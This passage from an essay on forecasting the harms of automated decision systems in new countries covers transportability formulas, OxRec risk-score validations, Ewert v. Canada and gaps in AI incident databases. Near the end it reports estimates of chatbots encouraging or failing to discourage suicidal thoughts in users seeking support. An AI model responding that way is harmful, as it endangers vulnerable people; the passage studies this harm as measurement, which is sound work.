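Places that adopt a programme early tend to differ from those that adopt it later. The economist Hunt Allcott showed this using 111 randomised trials of an American programme that sent households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Forecasts based on the first ten sites substantially overstated the savings at the rest. One reason was that electricity companies in environmentally minded areas were keener to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Williams writes that, more generally, experiments often take place first in the most favourable locations.

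This selection could make a forecast of harm too high or too low. Suppose the first agencies to buy fraud software are those with the most fraud, because they have the most to gain. In the earlier example, where 2% of a million claims were fraudulent, 73% of the software's flags were wrong. If 10% were fraudulent, the same software would flag 90,000 fraudulent claims and 45,000 honest ones, so only a third of its flags would be wrong. A forecast based on the high-fraud agencies would therefore underestimate the share of wrong flags at later adopters with less fraud.

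The first adopters might instead be governments that are unusually determined to punish claimants and face weak courts or few welfare lawyers. Forecasts based on their record would then exaggerate the danger for more cautious countries. Allcott's finding does not show which of these is more common, but it gives a forecaster a reason to find out why the source jurisdiction went first. American states with high food-stamp error rates, for example, have a strong financial reason to buy error-catching software early, and a state with a low rate should expect different results.

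### Whether a borrowed rule keeps its meaning

Legal scholars have a similar dispute about legal transplants, which are laws that one country copies from another. Alan Watson argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that borrowing is one of the main ways law changes. Rules have moved between very different societies for centuries, as Roman law did across Europe, so Watson thought a rule could become established in a society without fitting it closely. Pierre Legrand replied in *The Impossibility of "Legal Transplants"* (1997) that only a rule's words can move between countries. He argued that judges and officials interpret those words through their own legal culture, so the words become a different rule in the new country.

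The dispute matters to forecasters because governments often say that a foreign scandal cannot recur at home now that they have adopted the right safeguard. Suppose two countries both require a person to review every automated decision. In the first, reviewers have an hour per case and regularly overrule the software, while in the second they have two minutes and almost never do. Watson could argue that the rule had transferred successfully, and Legrand that the second country had never really adopted it. Neither would expect copying the text alone to give the second country the same protection as the first.

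Legrand's argument goes too far if it means that nothing can be learned from foreign law, since researchers can observe how officials in another country apply a rule and compare that with practice at home. Watson's history shows that rules are often borrowed, but not that they have the same effects afterwards. For a forecast, the number of decisions that reviewers overturn is more useful than the wording of the law.

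### From the size of a benefit to a faulty design

The economic studies measure the size of an effect, usually an intended one such as higher test scores or business profits. Warnings about AI often concern instead whether a faulty design will fail again. Evidence that the benefits of microcredit vary does not show that a calculation that is wrong in one country will be right in another.

The error in Robodebt's averaging of annual income, for example, comes from arithmetic and does not depend on Australian culture. Someone might earn 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then earn nothing and claim benefits in the second half. Averaging gives 1,000 dollars for each of the 26 fortnights, so this person appears to have been working while claiming.

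Averaging annual income across fortnights caused false accusations in Australia because entitlement there depends on income in each fortnight and people's earnings are uneven. The same calculation would be harmless in a country that assessed benefits on annual income. The nutrition programme in Bangladesh similarly failed because its design relied on a fact about Tamil Nadu that was not true in Bangladesh. Someone who dismisses a foreign scandal on grounds of context should therefore be able to name the local fact that would prevent it.

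The sceptical evidence applies more directly to forecasts of how often a fault will cause harm, but foreign evidence can still help with these. Dehejia and colleagues found they could pick good sources without knowing any effects in advance, by using a statistical measure of how much countries differ on several characteristics at once. The censuses closest to all the others on this measure were the best predictors. An agency could likewise compare benefit rules, appeal rights and caseloads before looking at any harm figures, and give more weight to the countries most like its own. It would have to use judgement to choose which characteristics to include, because too few welfare systems have measured harms to test the choice.

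The same team proposes a rule for deciding when foreign evidence is enough. A policymaker can rely on it if the whole range of likely results falls on one side of the threshold for changing the decision, and should gather local evidence if the range includes values on both sides. The agency whose risk of a scandal lay between 10% and 40% could order its audit straight away, because the whole range is above the 1% threshold for an audit. The 15% threshold for cancelling the software falls inside the range, so the agency would need evidence from its own claims before cancelling.

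## The view that the mechanism carries over but the numbers do not

Robodebt's averaging error could recur abroad, but the number of false debts it produced there would depend on how many claimants have uneven earnings and how officials handle the software's mistakes. On this view, a forecaster splits a foreign harm rate into components, keeps those that should be the same in both places, and replaces the others with local figures. Statisticians and economists have worked out when that procedure is valid, and researchers have tried something close to it with criminal-risk scores built in one country and used in others.

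### Conditions for moving a result

The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*, complain that researchers list reasons a result may not hold elsewhere but seldom state the assumptions that would justify extending it. Listing those reasons lets researchers look prudent without exposing an assumption to criticism.

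One example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures an effect separately for each age group. New York's population is older, so the average effect there will probably differ. If people of the same age respond the same way in both cities, one can estimate New York's average effect by multiplying each age group's Los Angeles effect by that group's share of New York's population and adding up the results.

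Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005), in *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences*, state the conditions under which a government can predict a job-training programme's effects from results elsewhere. Their notation also fits fraud software. Let D be 0 for a claimant in the source jurisdiction and 1 for a claimant in the target. Y(1) records whether the claimant would be falsely accused if the agency used the software, and Y(0) whether the claimant would be falsely accused if it did not. X is the set of features the forecaster has measured, such as whether the claimant's income is steady and whether an official checks each case.

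One condition is that there are no hidden differences. Among people with the same measured features, location makes no further difference to how they would fare:

D ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1)) | X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".

The other condition is overlap, which means that the kinds of people and institutions in the target also appear in the source. For some number δ above zero, and for every combination of features x,

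δ < Pr(D = 1 | X = x) < 1 − δ

If this probability were 1 for some combination of features, everyone with those features would live in the target jurisdiction, and the source's records would include no one like them.

When both conditions hold, and the source effects are themselves sound, the transport formula gives the forecast:

effect in target = Σ over groups (source effect in group × target share of group)

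Hotz and colleagues get valid estimates of a programme's effects in the source location by assuming that officials assigned people to it at random. Welfare agencies seldom introduce fraud software that way, so their records usually give gross harm rates, which include harm that would have happened without the software. The formula then transfers a gross rate to the new jurisdiction.

Pearl and Bareinboim express the assumptions as a diagram. Arrows run from causes to effects, such as from a claimant's income pattern to a wrong flag, and from there through an official's check to a debt notice. A square points at each step where the two places might differ, so leaving a square out means assuming that the step works the same way in both. If the only square points at income patterns, the formula applies. If squares point at every step, nothing carries over and researchers have to study the target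 from scratch.

For the cases in between, they say a result can be applied in another jurisdiction if every place-specific quantity in the final calculation can be observed there without introducing the programme. An agency can observe its share of irregular earners before it installs the software, but not how well its officials will correct it.

### A worked forecast

Suppose that in the source jurisdiction the software falsely accuses 1% of claimants with steady income and 20% of those with irregular income. Irregular earners make up 20% of claimants there, so the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%. In the target, half of all claimants have irregular income. The forecast for the target is therefore 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%, more than twice the source's rate, although the rate for each group is unchanged.

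If the target jurisdiction will also have an official review every case before the agency acts, and this review removes three quarters of the errors, the error rate falls from 10.5% to about 2.6%.

| | Irregular earners | False accusation rate | False accusations per million claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 20% | 4.8% | 48,000 |
| Target, no review | 50% | 10.5% | 105,000 |
| Target, review removes three quarters of errors | 50% | 2.6% | 26,250 |

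The target's rate could therefore be about double the source's or about half of it, depending on the review. The calculation does not support the "three quarters", which the forecaster assumed. If no source jurisdiction had such a review, the source records contain no claimants of the kind "irregular income, case reviewed", so the overlap condition fails and more data from unreviewed systems would not improve on the assumption.

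The source record still limits the target's possible error rate. If review can only remove errors, the rate lies between 0%, when reviewers catch every error, and 10.5%, when they approve whatever the software proposes. Review has to remove more than 54% of errors to bring the target's rate below the source's 4.8%. Officials can test in advance whether reviewers catch that many by giving them old cases whose correct outcome is known.

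Hotz and colleagues point out that features shared by everyone in a place fail the overlap condition, as when a programme moves from a farming economy to an urban one. Appeal rights, data-protection law and the definition of income are usually uniform within a country, so data from a single jurisdiction cannot show what would happen under different rules.

The groups must also be based on features people had before the software ran. Sorting claims into flagged and unflagged doesn't meet this condition, because the software determines which claims are flagged. The target has no share of flagged claims until the software runs there. Pearl and Bareinboim analyse a parallel case, in which a drug changes a biological marker that in turn affects a disease. They derive a different formula, which uses the marker's levels among people in the target who already take the drug. An agency could similarly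 run a pilot and find that the software flagged 5% of claims. Carrying over the finding that two thirds of flags were wrong would then imply false accusations against about 3.3% of claimants. That estimate is right only if two thirds of flags would be wrong in the target too.

### Four job-training programmes

Hotz and colleagues tested the approach on four American programmes for welfare recipients in the 1980s, in Arkansas, Virginia, San Diego and Baltimore. Each was a randomised experiment, so they could predict the results in one location from the other three and compare the prediction with what happened. The programmes shared a purpose but differed widely in cost and content. Arkansas spent $118 per trainee, mostly on group job searches, while Baltimore spent $953 and included on-the-job training. In the first year, training raised employment by 12 percentage points in San Diego and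 by 2 in Arkansas.

The analysis first had to exclude people who had no counterparts elsewhere. Only Arkansas had enrolled mothers of children under six, and Virginia had no men, so the analysis covers women whose children were all at least six. The method therefore could not predict what the programme would do for fathers in Virginia.

Next they matched each woman to the most similar woman in the other three locations, using schooling, ethnicity, marital status, number of children and earnings over the previous four quarters. They did this first for the control groups, which received no training. If matched women in the control groups fared differently, the data had missed some difference in the people or the local economy. If they fared alike but matched trainees did not, the programmes themselves must have differed.

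Among women who had worked in the past year, matching removed many of the differences between locations. It worked less well for women who had not worked, probably because it is hard to tell from four quarters of zero earnings why someone is out of work. Trainees were about as predictable as the control groups, which surprised the researchers because the programmes had looked so different.

A welfare agency could run the same control-group check before buying any software. It would compare how often caseworkers in the two countries made mistakes on similar claims when neither country used software. If the error rates differ, the matching missed some differences between the countries, and the forecaster has no reason to expect those differences to disappear once the software is in use.

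### Support factors and mechanism maps

The formula doesn't specify which features a forecaster should put into X. Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie address this in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). They argue that a cause almost never produces its effect without other conditions in place, which they call support factors. A match, for example, needs oxygen and a dry surface to light. They compare a cause and its support factors to the ingredients of a cake. If one is missing there is no cake, though a different recipe may also produce one.

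One of their cases is California's attempt to repeat Tennessee's success with smaller classes. California quickly cut class sizes across the state. Small classes presumably help by the same mechanism in both states, but California did not have enough of two of its support factors, qualified teachers and classrooms.

A harm has support factors too. Robodebt needed annual income totals, claimants with irregular work, a process that issued demands without a proper check, and a rule that left people to disprove the debt. Removing any one of these would have prevented much of the damage done this way, but not false accusations that arose in other ways, such as from wrongly matched identity records. A missing support factor therefore justifies a lower forecast only for the mechanism that depends on it.

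Williams (2017), in *External validity and policy adaptation*, turns this kind of thinking into a procedure called mechanism mapping. Williams wrote it for officials who want to import a policy that worked elsewhere, but it suits the forecasting of harm equally well:

1. Write out the theory of change, meaning the chain of steps from what the agency does to the final outcome.
2. Beside each step, write what has to be true of a place for that step to happen.
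3. Record what is actually true of the target.
4. Mark the steps where the two disagree.
5. Change the policy at those steps, or in the case of a harm, change the forecast.

Applied to Robodebt and an imaginary agency in another country, the map might look like this:

| Step towards the harm | What made it happen in Australia | What the agency finds at home |
|---|---|---|
| Software averages a year's income | Tax records gave yearly totals | Tax records give yearly totals |
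| The average misstates earnings | Entitlement depended on each fortnight, and many claimants had uneven work | Entitlement depends on each month, and half of claimants have uneven work |
| The agency demands repayment | Notices went out without a proper check | An official checks each case |
| The claimant fails to overturn it | Claimants had to find old payslips | Claimants have to find old payslips |

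The map draws attention to the third row. It leaves out general similarities between the countries, such as language or wealth, unless some step depends on them.

The map can also be used to update a number one step at a time. Suppose the rate for irregular earners was 20% because averaging misstated the income of 80% of them, half of those misstatements became demands, and claimants failed to overturn half of the demands (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20). If an official's check cuts the share of misstatements that become demands from 50% to 12.5%, the rate falls to 5%, which is the three-quarters reduction assumed earlier. But the steps may interact. If officials catch the obvious errors and leave the confusing ones, claimants may fail to overturn 90% of the remaining demands, and the rate becomes 9%.

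A later version of Williams's *External Validity and Policy Adaptation* (2018) opens with Zimbabwe's nationwide introduction of a new HIV treatment in 2015. The treatment had done better than the old one in randomised trials, and the World Health Organization backed it. But many Zimbabweans carry a gene variant that makes the body break down one of the drugs slowly, and at the standard dose some patients suffered hallucinations and depression. The drug attacked the virus in Zimbabwe as it had elsewhere, but the right dose was different.

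Williams describes a trade-off between how strong the outside evidence is and how much officials know about their own context. An agency that adapts an imported system to local conditions can rely less on the original version's record. An agency that knows little about its claimants might do better to copy a well-tested system exactly, while one with good local information has more to gain from changing it.

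### Several sources at once

Using more than one source jurisdiction helps account for national features such as appeal rights and review procedures, because these then vary across the data. Hotz and colleagues suggest fitting a simple model to the locations. Suppose three countries have officials review 0%, 40% and 80% of cases and, after adjustment for income patterns, falsely accuse 10%, 7% and 4% of claimants. A straight line through these points gives 5.5% for a target that will review 60%. With only two countries, a straight line would fit perfectly whatever the true relationship was. Even with three, the lower rates might be due to something else that the countries with more review have in common, such as better data.

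Pooling also requires deciding how much each source should count, and matching does this person by person. When Hotz and colleagues predicted outcomes in San Diego, they could pair each woman there with someone from Arkansas, Virginia or Baltimore, so a location with more women like those in San Diego automatically contributed more. Carlos Flores and Oscar Mitnik later extended the method to many sites at once, according to a World Bank blog post about it.

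A forecaster without individual records can weight whole countries by their similarity to the target. Suppose three source countries, listed from most to least similar, imply rates of 11%, 8% and 3% after adjustment for the target's income patterns. A plain average is 7.3%. Weights of 60%, 30% and 10% give 9.3%, while weights of 40%, 30% and 30% give 7.7%. Since nobody can yet test the weights, an honest forecaster would report all three results.

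### Criminal-risk scores outside the country that built them

The best available test of this view comes from prisons and probation. The Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, or OxRec, estimates the chance that a person leaving prison will commit a violent offence within one or two years. It combines 14 factors, including age, previous violent crime, length of sentence, employment and drug use. Researchers developed and first tested it on 47,326 people released in Sweden between 2001 and 2009, and several teams have since applied it to records from other countries.

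Those studies measure ranking accuracy and calibration. Ranking accuracy is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted frequencies match observed ones. A score can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, for example if it overstates everyone's risk by the same amount.

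*Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) tested OxRec on a national sample from the Netherlands. *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2022) followed people leaving two prisons in Tajikistan. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used prison and police records from the Thames Valley.

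| Place | People | Reoffended violently | Ranking accuracy | Unadjusted Swedish formula | After local re-estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 47,326 | 21% in two years | 0.76 | Built here | Not needed |
| Netherlands, released prisoners | 9,072 | 16% in two years | 0.68 | Predicted too many | Total matched |
| Netherlands, probation | 6,329 | 11% in two years | 0.68 | Predicted far too many | Total matched |
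| England | 1,770 | 43% in two years, counting suspects | 0.71 | Predicted too few | Total matched |
| Tajikistan | 970 | 15% in one year | 0.69 | Predicted too few | Total matched, with one item re-estimated |

Ranking accuracy fell in every new place but stayed well above chance, and it varied little between countries as different as the Netherlands and Tajikistan. The predictions were poorly calibrated in all of them, some too high and others too low. This is roughly what the middle view predicts.

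Applying the unadjusted formula to a new population in effect uses the transport formula, which averages the Swedish risk for each type of person over the types found in the new country. In the Netherlands, the error was close to the gap between the two countries' reoffending rates, which suggests that adjusting for the measured items did little to close that gap. In Tajikistan, the overall one-year reoffending rate was near Sweden's (15% against 12%), yet the formula underestimated risk for people at every level of predicted risk.

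Some of the English error came from how reoffending was counted, not from how people behaved. In the study, 1.73 times as many people reoffended as the formula predicted. But the English team counted anyone the police suspected of a violent offence, while the Swedish data counted only convictions, and official reoffending figures for the two countries are similar. A forecaster who compares "false accusations" across countries faces the same problem if one country counts debt notices and another counts only debts cancelled by a tribunal. *External validation of a risk assessment tool (OxRec) of violent reoffending*, a larger English study by Dickson, Short and colleagues, covers people released between 2008 and 2021 and uses a definition closer to the Swedish one, so it should help to show how much of the gap is real.

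Re-estimation changes surprisingly little. The Swedish formula for violent reoffending within two years is

risk = 1 − 0.6775<sup>exp(score)</sup>

where the score is a weighted sum of the person's characteristics. For Dutch prisoners, leaving aside a tiny constant for missing data, it becomes

risk = 1 − 0.7810<sup>exp(0.7644 × score)</sup>

The researchers reset the baseline from 0.6775 to 0.7810 and shrank the whole score by about a quarter, but kept the relative weights of the items.

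| Score | Risk by the Swedish formula | Risk by the Dutch version |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 13% | 11% |
| 0 | 32% | 22% |
| 1 | 65% | 41% |

The order of people is the same in both columns, so this re-estimation does not change ranking accuracy. It can still have large consequences for individuals. With a cut-off of 30%, a Dutch prisoner with a score of 0 would count as high risk under the Swedish formula but not under the Dutch one. The shrinkage also means that the same characteristics distinguished less sharply between Dutch prisoners than between Swedish ones, so the mechanism carried over in a weaker form.

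In Tajikistan that simple repair was not enough. The effect of time spent in prison differed so much from the effect in Sweden that the researchers had to estimate it again, and a forecaster could not have predicted the difference from Swedish records. Some 85% of the Tajik sample had served at least two years, against 4% in Sweden. The Tajik government had also announced a mass amnesty during the study, which may have changed what a long sentence indicated about a person.

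A well-calibrated score can still be unsafe to act on. With the corrected Dutch version, 73% of the prisoners above the 30% cut-off did not go on to commit a violent offence, and the cut-off identified only 12% of all the prisoners who did. A 10% cut-off identified 91% of violent reoffenders, but it also included 68% of the people who did not reoffend violently.

Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues found the same pattern in a medical setting in *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model* (September 2026). They tested a Swedish-built tool for estimating suicide risk on 16,130 people treated for self-harm at an Oxford hospital. Its ranking accuracy was 0.73, against 0.77 in Sweden, but 57% as many people died as it had predicted. After re-estimation, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 1.00, with a margin of error from 0.77 to 1.25. The margin is wide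 because only 106 people died, so even a large local sample may leave the estimated rate of a rare harm uncertain by about a quarter.

The favourable figures after re-estimation warrant some caution. Researchers reset the formula using the same people on whom they then checked it, so the predicted and actual totals were almost certain to agree. Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, is an author of all four studies. The studies test prediction, and none of them measures whether using the score improved anyone's treatment or reduced crime.

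### What the Dutch probation service did with OxRec

Dutch probation officers had used OxRec since 2018 when advising courts and prosecutors. *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment* (2022) defended that use by citing the tool's published formula, its validation in the Netherlands and its reports of both ranking accuracy and calibration. The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate later examined the software that officers were actually running and published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") in 2026. It found three faults and concluded that the tool had not made a single correct prediction since its introduction. The faults included swapped formulas, according to its press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026). In about 21% of cases, a correct version would have put the person in a different risk category, usually a higher one.

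The inspectors did not examine how far the errors had affected courts' decisions, and the probation service suspended OxRec in February 2026. Still, the case shows a gap in the validation evidence, because forecasts from foreign validation studies assume that the new country will install what the researchers tested. Fazel and colleagues had tested one formula on historical records, but the service accidentally used a different one, and nobody noticed for seven years.

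Staff were supposed to treat the score as an aid to their own judgement. In the worked forecast, a safeguard of this kind might remove three quarters of errors. The inspectors doubted that the safeguard worked. An internal podcast had told officers that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin, and the service had not explained the tool well enough for them to recognise an unreliable result.

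OxRec was also the best-tested of the imported tools. The service used three others for men convicted or suspected of sexual offences, and two of them (STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007) had never been validated on a Dutch population. The third, STATIC-99R, had been validated on one, but with data from 1995 to 2002.

### Ewert v. Canada

A score can fail to carry over between groups inside one country. Jeffrey Ewert, a prisoner who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and potential for violence. They included Static-99, the predecessor of the tool used on Dutch sex offenders, and the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which had a ranking accuracy of only 0.55 among released prisoners in Belgium, according to a study that Fazel and colleagues cite.

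In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held by seven to two that the Correctional Service of Canada had broken the federal prison statute, which requires it to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. The service had known for years of concerns that its risk-assessment tools might not work for Indigenous prisoners, but it kept using them without research to settle the matter. The majority did not find that the tools were inaccurate for Ewert, and it rejected his claim that their use violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

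The results mattered to Ewert because they can influence a prisoner's security classification, parole hearings and eligibility for escorted leave, as Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*. The ruling left the service to check the tools or stop using them, according to *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates*, a 2018 meadowlakeNOW news report from the day of the judgment.

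In terms of the transport formula, the service had assumed no hidden differences between Indigenous and other prisoners with the same score, and the court held that it had to test that assumption. National figures would not have revealed a problem. Suppose 1,000 prisoners are all given a 20% risk of reoffending. Of these, 800 are non-Indigenous and reoffend at 22.5%, while 200 are Indigenous and reoffend at 10%. Then 180 + 20 = 200 people reoffend, or 20% of the total. The score is calibrated for the country as a whole, but it is twice the actual reoffending rate of Indigenous prisoners.

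The judgment also put the burden of proof on the importer. Many disputes about foreign evidence depend on whether critics can show that a system will do harm in the new place. Under *Ewert*, at least for Canadian prisons, the agency using the tool has to take reasonable steps to find out whether it will.

### Features that nobody recorded

Critics of the middle view can accept its mathematics but doubt that anyone can use it. The formula requires data on the features that change the size of the harm, and records often omit them. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the problem with a variation on their two-city example, in which the researchers in Los Angeles record language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency has no influence on the treatment's effect, but it reflects age, which does. If New Yorkers with a given level of proficiency tend to be older than Angelenos with the same level, adjusting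 for proficiency gives the wrong answer. The data alone can't reveal the mistake, because they are equally compatible with a world in which the adjustment is correct.

The same thing could happen to the worked forecast. Suppose the 20% rate among irregular earners was an average of 5% for those who had help from a welfare adviser and 35% for those who had none, in equal numbers. The source jurisdiction did not record who had an adviser. If only one in ten irregular earners in the target has one, their rate is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 35% = 32%, and the overall rate is 16.5%, not 10.5%. The forecast would miss more than a third of the harm, even though the forecaster measured income and applied the formula correctly.

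Good evidence supports this objection. Outcomes for women with no recent work were hard to predict in the job-training study, and Dehejia and colleagues found that features of whole countries mattered more for prediction than features of individuals. Legal culture, a minister's temperament and an agency's habits rarely appear in a dataset.

As a partial remedy, Hotz and colleagues recommend using past values of the outcome, because whatever is unusual about a place has usually affected its earlier results too. For example, an agency's past rate of overturned decisions may reflect its advisers, managers and courts without anyone having to list them.

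A forecaster can also work out how large a hidden difference would have to be to change the decision. If the agency would cancel the software at an overall false accusation rate of 12%, the rate among irregular earners would only have to be 23% instead of 20%, a difference so small that the forecast is useless for that decision. If the agency would cancel only at 20%, the rate among irregular earners would have to reach 39%, so the forecast is much more reliable.

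Local re-estimation goes further, since it corrects the total without identifying what caused the discrepancy. The Dutch researchers never explained why fewer people reoffended in the Netherlands than in Sweden, and did not need to. But they had records of reoffending that existed whether or not anyone used OxRec, whereas there are no false accusations by fraud software to count until it has accused people. An agency can get a rough count by running the software on claims officials have already investigated, without acting on the results, but it would not learn how officials and claimants behave when the accusations are real.

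### Where the three views part

The disagreements between the three views come down to a few points:

- The starting figure. Those who see early harms as warnings for everyone begin with the foreign cases, and those who think local context decides begin with the country's own record, even a biased one. The middle view begins with foreign rates for each group and local shares of those groups.
- What justifies an exemption. On the first view a government has to change something before it can expect a better result. On the second, a different setting is reason enough to doubt the foreign forecast. On the middle view the government must name the step in the mechanism that will fail and show that it does.
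- Missing information. When nobody has recorded a feature that might matter, the first view counsels precaution and the second counsels collecting local data. The middle view reports a wider range, and acts only if the whole range points the same way.
- What would count against it. Many comparable adopters without hidden harm would undermine the first view. Foreign results that regularly predicted better than local data would undermine the second. The middle view would be in trouble if harm rates for the same kind of person, under the same kind of institution, differed as much between countries as the overall rates do.

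## Can the first country's record be read as a rate?

The middle view needs a harm rate from the source jurisdiction, but foreign records usually supply a count: so many lawsuits, scandals or entries in a database. Such a count is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × chance that a harm is recorded

Suppose a country with a strong press makes 1 million automated decisions a year, harms someone in 1 of every 10,000, and uncovers a fifth of those harms. Its record contains 20 incidents. A country with few investigative journalists makes 2 million decisions, harms someone in 3 of every 10,000, and uncovers 1% of the harms. Its record contains 6 incidents, although 600 people were harmed there, compared with 100 in the first country. Anyone who read these counts as rates would wrongly conclude that automated decisions cause harm more often in the first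 country.

### How harms drop out of the record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel of six steps between a harm and its entry in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The losses compound, so if 80% of harms get through each step, the database captures 26% of them, and if half do, it captures 1.6%. Two countries with identical harms could therefore have counts that differ by a factor of 17.

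A shocking answer from an American chatbot is likely to be recorded because it is sudden, obviously produced by AI, and written in English. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English will probably not be. The Dutch parents whom the tax authorities profiled for years would have been missed at the first step because they did not know about the profiling.

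The best-known public collections of AI incidents all rely on published reports. Editors of the AI Incident Database and of AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) review material that contributors send in, most of it journalism. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to sort news articles for its monitor. In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of AI incidents and hazards worldwide.

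*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examines the first two collections as they stood in May 2024. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) calculates Africa's share of the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor from February 2020 to July 2026.

| Collection | Skew by country | Skew by language or contributor |
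|---|---|---|
| AIAAIC | United States 46.9%, United Kingdom 6.5%, China 5.9%, India 2.3% | Not measured |
| AI Incident Database | African countries 4.2% | Seven submitter names supplied over 70% of incidents; the top sources were British and American outlets, led by the Guardian |
| OECD monitor | African countries 1.3% | Until November 2024, a feed of over 150,000 English-language articles a day |

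The last entry comes from the OECD's *Event Registry data*, a note on the monitor's earlier method. Africa has roughly 18% of the world's population, more than 1.5 billion people, and the United States has about 4%. Differences in AI use must explain part of the gap in counts, but the counts cannot show how much.

Counts also depend on how hard editors search. In early 2026 Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, searched news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and Southeastern Europe for cases the database had missed. At least ten of the 109 records added in that period concern Albania, Kosovo, Croatia or Bulgaria, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). One of the Croatian cases dates from 2023, so adding it raised Croatia's count without any change in AI there.

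Trends in incident reports are also hard to read as harm rates. Reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but Atherton told Booth (*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, 2026) that part of the rise reflects closer media scrutiny. An OECD presentation, *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), found that incidents grew in number but remained a stable share of all AI-related news events. That share is not a harm rate either, because the amount of news about AI is a poor measure of how much people use it.

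### From a count to a trend

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for using such records. It begins with a question in a format they call SORT, which stands for subject at risk, opportunity for harm, risk event and timeframe: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The welfare agency might ask, "Among benefit claims that the software checks, how many lead to a false accusation each year?" To write the question, the analyst has to choose between claims checked and claims flagged as the denominator. In the earlier example, that choice made the difference between a harm rate of 2% and one of 67%.

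The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

1. A figure read directly from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. A figure built by combining partial sources, such as a survey and a company's usage statistics.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate at all.

Analysts must abstain if the experts cannot agree or if their range spans more than a factor of 100. Mengesha and colleagues treat abstention as a finding, since it shows that nobody can yet give even the order of magnitude. The result gets the same confidence level as the weaker of the two estimates.

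If both estimates are good enough, the analyst compares two periods. A harm is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, "concentrating" if exposure falls while harm per exposure rises, and "receding" if neither rises.

Their main example shows what goes wrong without this procedure. They asked how often, when Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024, with one harm each. For 2025 it found 12 entries and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

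The 5,000-fold increase in one year does not reflect an equal growth in harm, because two of the 12 entries account for nearly all of the total. One rests on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters designed to promote harms such as suicide. Both summarise wider patterns, as does a third entry. Of the remaining nine, six describe individual people and three describe safety tests in which researchers drew bad answers out of chatbots. A row in the database can therefore stand for one death or for a whole population of users. The number of entries about individuals rose from two to six.

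Mengesha and colleagues built their own estimate from tier 2 evidence. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often successive models answered such conversations badly. Applying those figures to all chatbots used in the United States gave these totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
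| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful responses rose by about two thirds while the rate nearly halved, which is classified as "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty in all four totals, Mengesha and colleagues gave "mitigating" a probability of only 58.6%, with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". The database's upper figure of 110,025 is under 3% of the 4 million harmful responses estimated for 2025, but that estimate assumes that every chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers, behaves like ChatGPT.

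The method tolerates incomplete data because it compares one place with itself over time. If a database captures 1% of harms in both years, the trend is still right. A forecaster comparing two countries cannot rely on this, because the chance of a harm being recorded differs between them. A falling rate in the source jurisdiction may be good evidence that safeguards there are working, but it does not show what level of harm to expect in the target jurisdiction.

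### Miles driven

Self-driving cars are the exception, because their makers must report crashes, and distance driven is a natural measure of exposure. American regulators recorded 537 crashes involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Recorded crashes nearly doubled, but the estimated rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

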